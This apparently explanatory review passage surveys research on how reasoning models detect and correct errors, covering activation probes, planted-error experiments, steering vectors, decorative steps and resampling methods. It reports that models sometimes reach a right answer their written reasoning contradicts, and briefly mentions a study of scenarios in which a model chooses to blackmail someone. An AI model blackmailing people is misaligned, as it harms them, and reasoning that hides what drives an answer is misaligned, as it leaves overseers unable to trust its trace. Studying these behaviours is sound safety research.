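Such a probe is usually evaluated by its AUROC. If every wrong trace is paired with every right one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong trace gets the higher error score. For example, if three wrong traces score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong trace scores higher in five of the six pairs. The AUROC is then 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

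On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary language model, reached an AUROC of 0.95. The model's own confidence ratings reached only 0.67, since they averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. The probe reached 0.79 using activations from only the first step of the trace, while a classifier using only the words of that step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude from this gap of 0.20 that models detect their errors internally and conceal them.

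The probe results do not establish that the model detects an error before it writes a correction. The text classifier uses only which words occur, so a careful reader might find more information in the same step. A probe can also score well by recognising hard problems, without detecting any error in the trace, and after one step the trace may not contain an error yet.

To control for difficulty, the team compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts got higher error scores in four ordinary models, though only slightly in one of them, and each comparison used 13 to 24 problems. In the one reasoning model tested, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, right attempts scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance. Another result also suggests that the probe's scores reflect difficulty. When Qwen2.5-3B made 12 attempts at each problem,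 choosing the one with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, so a probe that could separate right from wrong attempts at a single problem with an AUROC of 0.95 should have done much better.

The activations just before a model reconsiders are more relevant to self-correction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut the traces of six reasoning models into pieces wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check" began a new line of reasoning. A language model judged whether the intermediate answer in each piece was right, and the probe predicted this from the activations at the end of the piece. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.84 on competition maths and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probe's probabilities were also fairly accurate,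 so answers it rated 80% likely to be right were right roughly 80% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then stopped traces as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a high enough probability of being correct. This reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. So the models often kept reconsidering after reaching an answer that the probe could already identify from their activations as probably right.

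### Why a model might give an answer it can recognise as wrong

A model chooses the answer it assigns the highest probability, so that probability can't also show that the answer is wrong. Detecting the error takes a separate evaluation. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall a name and still recognise that the one they just said is wrong. Likewise, a model can evaluate the question and answer together once the answer is complete.

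One experiment tested this on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B, which is not a reasoning model. When shown its own answers, Gemma confirmed 98% of the right ones but rejected only 32% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, activations at the line break after the answer predicted which ones Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.96. The best combination of outward measures, such as its stated confidence, reached 0.72. The line break comes before the instruction to check the answer, so Gemma had evaluated the answer before being asked to.

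To find out whether Gemma uses this information, the team replaced the internal representation of each answer with an average. Gemma could then barely detect errors, and its sensitivity, *d*′, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Next, the team restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time, a method called activation patching. Restoring the activations at the line break brought *d*′ back to 0.89. Probes could also read information about the coming verdict at two later positions, but restoring the activations there had no effect, so Gemma apparently didn't use that information.

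Gemma often detected an error but failed to correct it. When it rejected a wrong answer, it changed that answer 97% of the time, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on the same kind of signal mid-trace, but their experiments did not test this.

### Corrections that the trace doesn't mention

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted errors in the traces of four reasoning models and scored the conclusion of the trace separately from the final answer. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening says that 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces continued from there, calculated that 10 eggs were left and concluded that Janet makes $20.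 After the trace ended, it used 3 + 4 = 7 and 9 remaining eggs to reach the correct answer, $18, without ever mentioning an error.

On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, this happened in 55% to 78% of cases for the three models trained on R1's traces. They corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected it in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on competition problems. It also recovered without a written correction in 20.1% of the GSM8K cases.

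The team ruled out memorised answers by changing the names and numbers in the problems. The models trained on R1's traces still recovered silently in 69% to 72% of cases. The team also varied what surrounded the planted error. The table shows how often a wrong trace led to a right answer on GSM8K.

| Condition | R1-trained, 8B | R1-trained, 14B | R1-trained, 32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
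| Error only | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% | 20.1% |
| "Wait" added after the error | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.3% | 3.0% |
| Trace ended right after the error | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| Question hidden | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 12.1% |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% | 12.2% |

The added "Wait" lowered the rate of silent recovery because models more often fixed the error within the trace. On the egg problem, though, the 32-billion-parameter model continued with "that doesn't seem right", redid the sum, and got $20 again. Its final answer was still the correct $18, but it made that correction later, without expressing any doubt.

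Phan and colleagues attribute these recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that the model reworks the problem when it writes the answer and gets it right, without having noticed the earlier error. To test this explanation, they hid the question, reasoning that the model would then have to rely on the faulty trace. But in the egg example the trace still contains the 16, the 3, the 4 and the $2, so the model could redo the calculation from those. The high recovery rates when the trace ended right after the error also fit the simpler explanation, because the model then had to do the rest of the problem in the answer.

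Recalculation would also explain why the models rarely recover from their own mistakes. Without planted errors, between 0% and 11% of the traces that reached a wrong conclusion led to a right answer, depending on the model and the test (at most 1.9% of all problems). This is far below the rates for planted errors. The models almost never make a mistake like 3 + 4 = 6 themselves, so when one is planted, a second calculation removes it. But if a model misreads a problem by itself, it will probably misread it again.

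Whichever explanation is right, a study that checks only final answers would count such traces as self-correction, and one that searches for "wait" would miss the correction. However, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), which used tasks such as four-by-four Sudoku, reports no case in which a model corrected an error without first writing that it had made one.

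A model can reverse its answer without writing anything. Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning in activations and write no trace. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which option such a model preferred at each internal step of multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the model held one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another, held that for at least three steps, and gave it as its final answer. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question (72% of reversals, against 25% by chance), and 52% of reversals ended at the correct answer.

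### The critique vector

To find out what happens inside a model during silent recovery, Phan and colleagues compared two runs on each of 1,000 problems. One had a planted error and the other did not, and both ended in the right answer. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer and subtracted the ordinary run from the one with the error:

critique vector = mean(*h* with error, recovered) − mean(*h* without error)

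They then checked which words this direction makes more probable. The list included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait", "but" and "however" for the largest model.

A weakness of this comparison is that the two kinds of run also differ in whether the trace contains an error at all. A probe trained to tell them apart classed 64% to 68% of the runs in which the model had *not* recovered as recoveries. The researchers are reassured that this is near 50%, but a probe that detected only recovery would have classed close to 0% of those runs as recoveries. A new probe, trained on runs that all had planted errors, did separate recoveries from failures, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. However, its activations came from the answer tokens, where a recovering model is already writing numbers that contradict the trace, so it can't show that the model detected the error before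 correcting it.

Steering gives better evidence that the vector matters. The team gave the models worked solutions to olympiad-level problems and had them look for mistakes. With the vector added, the models found the error in about 5 percentage points more of the faulty solutions, and with it subtracted, they found the error in fewer. On GSM8K solutions with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 77% without steering, almost 90% with the vector added and slightly over 50% with it subtracted. Steering with the model's internal representation of the word "wrong" had small and inconsistent effects, so the vector does more than evoke a word.

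On ordinary problems the gains were small. Adding the vector changed accuracy on MATH-500 by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. On AIME 2024, two of the four models solved one more problem out of 30, and the other two showed no gain. Qwen3-4B improved more on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 62.9%, but it solves about 96% of those problems elsewhere in the paper, so something else lowered its score in that test.

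### What sets off the words

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of backtracking in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. They took activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually near the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the average activations to get a direction. Adding this direction to the activations while the model wrote made it backtrack more. It worked better than a direction taken from the moment of backtracking, so the change appears to begin before the model writes "wait".

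The researchers also gave the same traces to the base model, which had no reasoning training, and computed a direction from its activations. Adding this direction to the reasoning model caused backtracking about as well as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction caused backtracking in the base model. The base model's direction did not simply make "wait" more probable. Apparently, the base model already represented something relevant, and later training connected it to backtracking.

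It is unclear what the direction represents. It was present through much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent or didn't backtrack when it was present. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, so part of the direction's effect may be a general response to disturbance.

*From Emergence to Control* compares activations just before "wait" with activations at the same kind of token, such as a full stop, where no reflection followed. The difference between them gives a direction that is distinct from the model's internal code for the word "wait". Adding this direction to a small R1-trained model's activations raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.1% to 87.4%, but made the traces twice as long. Subtracting it shortened the traces by 22% and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, which means that much of the reflection it removed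 had little effect on accuracy.

Features that make a model more likely to write "wait" don't necessarily promote useful checking. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found that strengthening the features that most favoured "wait" often made a model repeat the word endlessly. On 100 maths problems, strengthening one of these features cut accuracy from 81% to 61%. Some features that made "wait" less likely led the model to return to its first approach or express uncertainty.

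By contrast, checking depended on a specific mechanism in a model trained only on the number game Countdown. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) could switch off the model's self-verification by disabling as few as three attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They found similar components in the base model and in a general DeepSeek-R1 model.

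The text alone can also prompt a restart. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B, which has no reasoning training, towards concepts unrelated to the question. When asked how to calculate a probability, the model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. It restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved its answer in 3.8%. Without steering, it never restarted.

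Reading the off-topic text was enough to trigger restarts, even though they look as if the model had sensed the interference. The researchers had an *unsteered* copy of the model continue the off-topic openings. It restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, against 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching comparison, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer, against about 50% for the steered model. *From Emergence to Control* reports a similar effect in a small base model, which reflected in 0.6% of its own answers but in 18.6% of cases when it continued a reasoning model's trace from just before a "wait".

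Detecting an error by reading one's own text is still detection, and it involves activations. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features that distinguish on-topic from off-topic answers. Disabling them reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while disabling random features had no such effect. So the features contribute to restarts, but most restarts don't depend on them.

### Why some error signals can be read but not used

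Yuan and colleagues call their error signal diagnostic rather than causal, which seems to conflict with these steering results. They tried to use the signal to improve answers, with little success. Subtracting the error direction during generation raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points, and asking only after answers known to be wrong raised it by just 1. Patching activations from a correct trace into a new attempt cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending the two sets of activations equally cut it to zero.

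The patching result is weak support for this. Kumaran's team moved activations between two runs over the same text, but Yuan's team moved them between different traces, which made the output incoherent. We can learn little about what a model's error signal does when the model can no longer write coherently. In the same set of tests, subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which is probably only about two more correct answers out of 15.

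The studies also steered different directions and measured different outcomes. Yuan and colleagues changed a direction that separates wrong traces from right ones and tested whether the model then produced right answers, while Ward and colleagues tested whether a direction that precedes backtracking made the model backtrack. A signal could make a model recheck its work without supplying the missing idea. Yuan and colleagues also intervened only on ordinary models, and in Ward and colleagues' experiments, too, the base model had the relevant direction but didn't use it. Yuan and colleagues state that reinforcement learning does not close the gap between detecting an error and fixing it, but for their reasoning model they report only that a probe could read the signal.

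The gap does appear in reasoning models, though. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had Qwen3 models pause and ask a question about their own reasoning. In most tests, a copy of the same model answered it. Activations from before and after the question predicted fairly well whether the attempt would succeed. But when the researchers used a low predicted chance of success as the cue to rewrite a step, the rewriting made correct attempts wrong as often as it corrected wrong ones.

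Training a model to announce corrections didn't make it better at correcting errors either, at least in the one attempt by McKenzie and colleagues. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples that acknowledge a mistake and then answer properly. Under steering, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. A model can thus detect an error and fail to correct it, or write the words of a correction without getting better at correcting. In the egg problem, a model also corrected an error without writing those words.

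## Does the reconsideration change the answer that follows?

A model could detect an error, write "wait" and still give the answer it would have given otherwise. Researchers test whether a reconsideration affects the answer by altering the trace and checking how the model then answers. They delete passages, forbid certain words, change numbers, plant errors or have the model rewrite part of the trace. Some of these experiments suggest that most reconsideration has no effect on the answer, while in others it is among the most influential parts of the trace. The results depend heavily on whether there was an error to correct and whether the model had already settled on an answer.

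### Most checks find nothing to correct

*First Try Matters* analysed 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A language model marked every line that gave an answer, and a program checked each answer. The text between two successive answers counted as a reflection. A reflection was confirmatory if a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same, and corrective if a wrong answer became right. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. Between 16.8% and 47.8% of the models' tokens came after their first answer, and this text raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

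Models also check intermediate results before they have an answer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (*Self-Verification Dilemma*, 2026) had GPT-5 sort reflective steps into "rethinks", which change the strategy, and "rechecks", which verify an earlier result. In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of reflective steps, and roughly 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

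Checks that rarely change the answer may still be useful, because a check that finds nothing wrong should leave the answer alone. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a calculation and gets 50 of them wrong. It checks every result, corrects 30 of the 50 errors and never spoils a right answer. The other 970 checks, or 97%, are confirmatory, meaning that they leave the answer unchanged. Yet checking raises accuracy from 95% to 98%. A high share of confirmatory checks may therefore mean only that the model is usually right.

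The same objection applies to experiments that delete or alter a check in a correct trace. The answer should stay the same however good the check is, so an average effect near zero is not evidence that checking does nothing. A fair test needs some errors for the checks to catch. Researchers can remove checks from all attempts, including those that would have gone wrong, and compare overall accuracy. They can also plant an error, or study problems where the model hasn't settled on an answer.

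Another measure is how often the answer after a wrong one is right. *First Try Matters* reports a rate between 3.6% and 5.9% for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Qwen3-8B's traces. That is low even if some of the problems were beyond the models' ability. Training on more examples of successful correction did not help. The Llama model corrected 5.3% of its wrong answers when every training trace contained a correction and 5.0% when none did.

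Reflection may be more useful in training than when the trained model answers a question. The researchers cut training traces after the first, second or a later answer, and gave each model the same total amount of text. Models that learned from traces with six answers scored 4.05 points higher than those that learned from traces with one. Almost all of this gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers. The researchers suggest that a trace with many reflections shows the model several ways to solve the same problem.

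### Stopping the checks

The simplest way to remove late reflections is to stop the trace at the first answer. When the researchers did this with Qwen3-8B, using a small model to detect the answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% and the traces became 30% shorter. The late reflections had therefore removed about a fifth of the errors. Part of the loss may come from the detector, which could stop a trace before the model had reached an answer.

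Long and colleagues intervened earlier in the trace. Whenever a classifier detected the start of a recheck, their software inserted "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." In a second version, the software first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of past traces and intervened only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. Neither version targeted rethinks. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

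| Model | No intervention | All detected rechecks suppressed | Only rechecks likely to be unnecessary suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% |

This test answers the objection about idle checks because it includes attempts that contained errors. Suppressing every detected recheck reduced accuracy in all three models, so at least a few of the rechecks were useful. Selective suppression avoided most or all of that loss and still shortened traces by 8% to 9%. Apparently, the useful checks tend to occur at recognisable kinds of step.

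The checks could be more valuable than these losses suggest, because models sometimes resumed checking after the inserted sentence, so the software did not remove all of it. They could also be less valuable, because the inserted sentence states that the result is fine, which could mislead the model when the result is wrong.

### Forbidding the words

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) left the models free to check their reasoning but suppressed the words that usually signal a check. They reduced the probability of every token matching "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "check" or a dozen other words to practically zero.

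On three sets of competition problems, the traces of three models trained with reinforcement learning became 13% to 31% shorter, while accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four. The models still checked their work. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations, but it no longer worked through the same algebra five times.

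Both experiments tested QwQ-32B, so their results can be roughly compared. On the three competitions that both teams used, the model's average score rose 1.2 points when the words were removed and fell 2.9 points when the checks were removed. This is what one would expect if the check matters and the wording doesn't. However, two of the competitions have only 30 problems each, and the teams ran the model under different conditions. Wang and colleagues also counted any trace that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong, which favored shorter traces regardless of the quality of their reasoning.

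Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned from the outputs of larger ones, depended more on the words. Without those words, their accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training method. A model that learned to reason by imitation may have learned the checking and the phrasing as one habit. QwQ seemed to have done so when it failed to question errors written in an unfamiliar style. But size could also explain some of the difference, because the smaller Qwen3 models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, against 32 billion.

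Paraphrasing the trace is a less blunt test of style. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), an ordinary language model paraphrased the first part of a reasoning model's trace, and the reasoning model then continued from the paraphrase. In untouched traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share fell to 6.8% in the paraphrases. The reasoning models kept the more assertive style, and only 7.6% of the sentences they wrote next expressed doubt. Of the seven interventions in the study, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently.

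Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt help models recover from errors. Their result is compatible with this but doesn't isolate the effect of doubt, because the paraphrase also changed the rest of the style and the length of the reasoning. Traces became 22% to 62% shorter in seven of the nine models and more than three times as long in the other two. A model that stops early may miss an error because it did less reasoning, whether or not it expresses doubt.

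### Scoring one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, developed the True-Thinking Score, which measures how much each step of a trace affects the answer. They revised the paper in May 2026 to include newer models. The score uses forced answering. After a given step, the researchers add "The final result is" and record the probability of *A*, the answer the model gives after its full trace. They then repeat this with altered versions of the step and of its context, which is everything before the step. They alter a step by adding a random number from −3 to 3 to the quantities in it, or by deleting the step if it contains no numbers. They alter the numbers in the context in the same way.

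The score combines two differences:

necessity = P(*A* | context, step) − P(*A* | context, altered step)

sufficiency = P(*A* | altered context, step) − P(*A* | altered context, altered step)

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Necessity is close to what earlier researchers had measured, and the objection about idle checks applies to it directly, because a further check adds nothing if the context already supports the right answer. The objection applies less to sufficiency, because the altered context contains errors that a correct check can fix.

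Suppose a model works out how much Janet earns from her eggs, gets $18 and then checks the sum. These are invented probabilities for two possible versions of that check:

| | Context intact: check kept / altered | Context altered: check kept / altered | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the model can use | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.205 |
| Check the model ignores | 0.960 / 0.960 | 0.204 / 0.200 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

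When tested for necessity, the two checks appear to contribute almost equally little to the answer. Only the test with altered context shows that the model would rely on one of them if its earlier working were wrong.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 (about a trillion parameters) and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had a smaller share of decorative steps. Most decorative steps were calculations, so the problem is not limited to self-correction.

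Some self-correction moments do score near zero. In one problem, a model calculates that the side of an octagon cut from a square is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", works the value out to more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Each sentence of this check scores below 0.005. By this measure, the check would not have helped even if the numbers before it had been wrong.

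The cut-off of 0.005 is arbitrary. In a model the researchers examined in detail, the average step score on AIME problems was only about 0.03, and just 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. With a somewhat higher cut-off, far more steps would count as decorative.

A more serious limitation is that forced answering measures only a step's immediate contribution. A sentence such as "Wait, let me check the sign" contains no result. Its purpose is to make the model write a calculation that may reveal an error. Because the model has to answer before it can write that calculation, the sentence can score zero even if it begins the passage that corrects the error.

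Zhao and colleagues also had Nemotron3-Super-120B answer from finished traces with some steps removed. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely changed accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The low-scoring steps were therefore redundant once the trace was finished, but the test can't show that the model would have reached the same point without writing them, since any errors they helped correct had already been corrected.

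Fine-tuning a model on shortened traces comes closer to a fair test, because the model must then solve new problems in the shorter style. After training on 300 such traces, the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron3-Nano still scored 88% on MATH, and its average trace shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488 (the paper gives the reduction as 66%). On primary-school problems, accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. The model could evidently do without much of its usual trace, but the test does not separate checks from other low-scoring steps.

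### Making a model use its own check

Zhao and colleagues tested whether they could make a model use a correct check that would otherwise not affect its answer. They averaged the activations of steps with very high scores, subtracted the average for steps that scored zero, and called the difference the TrueThinking direction. They then added this direction to the activations of a chosen step.

One test used cases in which the model answered correctly despite an error planted in one step. Adding the direction to that step should make the model rely on the error and answer incorrectly. With the best layer for each method, this happened in 49.8% of MATH cases for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, compared with 2.0% for a random direction. The effect was much weaker in a Llama model trained the same way, at 14.0% compared with 5.0% for a random direction.

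The reverse test used planted errors that had misled the model. Subtracting the direction restored the right answer in 69.2% of cases for the first model and 54.2% for Llama, but subtracting random directions also restored it in 30.2% and 47.9% of cases, respectively. Disturbing a misleading step is often enough to stop a model from following it, so this test is weaker evidence about the direction itself.

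The researchers applied the same method to decorative checks. They chose cases in which errors in earlier steps had led the model to a wrong answer because it did not use the correct check that followed. Adding the TrueThinking direction to the words of the check led to the right answer in at most about 51% of these cases. It is harder to say how much of the recovery is specific to that direction, because random directions also often restored right answers in the other test.

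Jia and Mu (2026) had less success with steering. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, they trained a probe to recognise when a model was following a planted error, then steered against the probe's direction while the model wrote its continuation. No single direction made a difference, but a combination of eight changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases in which the model had followed the error. Zhao and colleagues had altered the activations of the misleading step and asked for the answer straight away, which may be easier than changing how a model develops its reasoning over several sentences.

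### Planting an error for the model to catch

Jia and Mu's main experiment gives the model an error and lets it keep writing. They took correct solutions with at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In an apple problem, the original step reads 5 + 3 = 8 and the altered one reads 5 + 7 = 12. The model can do one of three things:

- **Follow the error** and conclude that there are 12 apples.
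- **Correct it**, for example with "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7."
- **Bypass it** by concluding that there are 8 apples, without a word about the 12.

The table shows how often each model followed the error. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K (primary-school maths) | MMLU (knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
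| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma had correctly answered 86.5% of the questions in GSM8K, 74.8% in MMLU and 57.9% in BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps are decorative on tasks that are easy for the model and determine the answer on hard ones. The model can ignore a wrong line in an easy sum because it can redo the sum correctly, but on a hard problem it has little to go on except what it has written.

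The three tests also used different kinds of errors. The GSM8K errors were wrong numbers or operations, while the others were misleading claims, such as confidently asserting the wrong option. To separate the two explanations, Jia and Mu tested misleading claims on GSM8K, and Gemma followed only 6.5% of them. They also changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, and Gemma followed 64.5% of those errors.

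The statistical model attributes 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. This overstates the role of difficulty relative to the type of error. On the same multistep arithmetic problems, Gemma followed just 18.6% of the misleading claims, so the type of error mattered a great deal there. The statistical model could not detect this effect because its hardest category contained only changed numbers. Comparisons within MMLU are more convincing because the format and the types of error stay the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in questions on global facts.

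The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high as well. Two people labelled a sample of 500 continuations without seeing the original labels. In a set of BIG-Bench Hard continuations originally labelled as following the error, they found that 40% had bypassed it. The software had mislabelled these because it misread answers given as words or letters. In a small random sample, they found that 0% of continuations followed the error on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard. These rates rise in the same order as the original ones, but less steeply.

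### Where bypass ends and correction begins

Jia and Mu used a language model to decide whether a continuation had corrected the error or bypassed it, and its verdict depended on the instructions. If a model writes "So she has 8 apples total", it has used the right number without mentioning the wrong one. This might count as an implicit correction under one set of instructions and a bypass under another. Jia and Mu graded the same 15,336 continuations, all of which had avoided the error, with four versions of the instructions. The share graded as bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

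The human annotators rarely disagreed with each other, and they found far fewer corrections than labelling under the original instructions had. Of 119 continuations that the study had labelled as corrections, they classed 86 as bypasses. The strictest definition of correction matched their judgments best, at 84%, compared with 63% for the original version. The annotators largely agreed on whether a model had *followed* an error, and changing the instructions made little difference to those labels, so the rates of following errors are more reliable than any count of corrections.

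The word "correction" therefore needs careful reading in studies of this kind. A bypass resembles the unwritten corrections that Phan and colleagues found. Jia and Mu count a correction only when the final answer is right, so they can't show how often a model writes that it made an error but still gives a wrong final answer.

Only one of the three models Jia and Mu tested, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model. They altered steps in the final explanation it wrote after its reasoning trace. The model could therefore look back at the completed trace, which may be why it followed so few errors.

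Von Recum and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on 1,157 maths, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They interrupted each reasoning trace at five points, inserting wrong steps, false mathematical facts, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the beginning of a trace about another topic. The models nearly always recovered in at least five of eight continuations, and the two strongest kept more than 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row. Sentences expressing doubt became much more common after a disruption, then returned to their usual rate within about five sentences.

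This timing suggests that the doubt is a response to the disruption. For instance, after a paragraph about slavery in the United States appeared in an algebra problem, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and restated that the problem was about a two-digit number. But traces that ended in the right answer contained only slightly more doubt than those that didn't, so expressing doubt did not guarantee recovery.

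To test whether "Wait" helps, the researchers added it directly after each disruption in the logic problems. When the disruption was an unrelated trace, the share of cases in which most continuations were right rose by 6.6 to 20.5 percentage points, depending on the disruption's position. After a wrong step, the gain was less than 1 point, because the models already recovered from most wrong steps. The gain might have been larger on problems near the limit of the models' ability.

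Recovery also depended more on the model than on the text. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued a trace from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the small model continued QwQ's traces, which were full of the stronger model's habits, it recovered in only 67.1% of cases, barely more than the 65.3% it reached with its own traces.

### Resampling while the answer is still open

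A model may ignore an inserted error or sentence because it doesn't resemble anything the model would write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using scenarios where a model can blackmail someone. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hesitate. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects when the model produced them itself, after the researchers had it rewrite the passage from that point until a suitable one appeared.

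They also found that deleted content often returns. If a researcher removes a plan from a trace, the model may write the same plan a few sentences later. A deleted check could reappear in the same way, and the answer would then stay the same even if the check was essential.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore avoid handwritten edits. They go to the point just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning and compare their final answers with those of 100 continuations that include the original sentence. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

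importance = Σ *p*(*a*) × ln [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)]

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of continuations that end in answer *a* without the sentence, *q*(*a*) is the share with it, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose 80% of continuations end in 19 and 20% in 20 with the sentence, and the split is 50–50 when a different sentence replaces it. The importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. It would be 0 if the sentence made no difference to the split.

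The team applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Sentences that set out a plan, and those that expressed uncertainty or backtracked, were more important on average than sentences that recalled facts or calculated.

Forced answering on the same traces ranked calculations first instead. Both results make sense. A model's decision to convert a number to decimal largely settles the calculation that follows, so replacing one line of that calculation changes little. But the model can't give the right answer until it has done the calculation, so forced answering credits the line where the result appears. This supports the worry that the True-Thinking Score, which also relies on forced answering, undervalues sentences that redirect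 the reasoning.

*Thought Anchors* answers the objection about idle checks more directly than most of the other studies, because its problems were hard enough that the model might get them right or wrong, and half of the traces were wrong. The researchers also excluded every sentence after the point where at least 98% of continuations gave the same answer. *Thought Anchors* therefore found influential backtracking before the model had settled on an answer, while *First Try Matters*, which studied only what came after the first answer, found mostly confirmation. Scalena and colleagues' confidence curves would lead one to expect both results.

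However, the divergence measures how much the model uses a backtrack, not whether the backtrack helps. It is never negative, so a harmful backtrack can score as highly as a helpful one. The averages are also uncertain because they come from 20 traces from one main model.

The result also doesn't cover every kind of reconsideration. Bogdan and colleagues put sentences that verify earlier steps into a separate category, "self checking", and did not single it out as having a large effect on the answer. Certain attention heads drew heavily on these sentences when processing later text, but this kind of attention only weakly predicted a sentence's effect on later sentences (a correlation of 0.22). The division matches Long and colleagues' distinction between rethinks and rechecks. They chose not to suppress rethinks because they regarded them as essential on hard problems, so their experiment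 doesn't show what a model would lose without rethinks.

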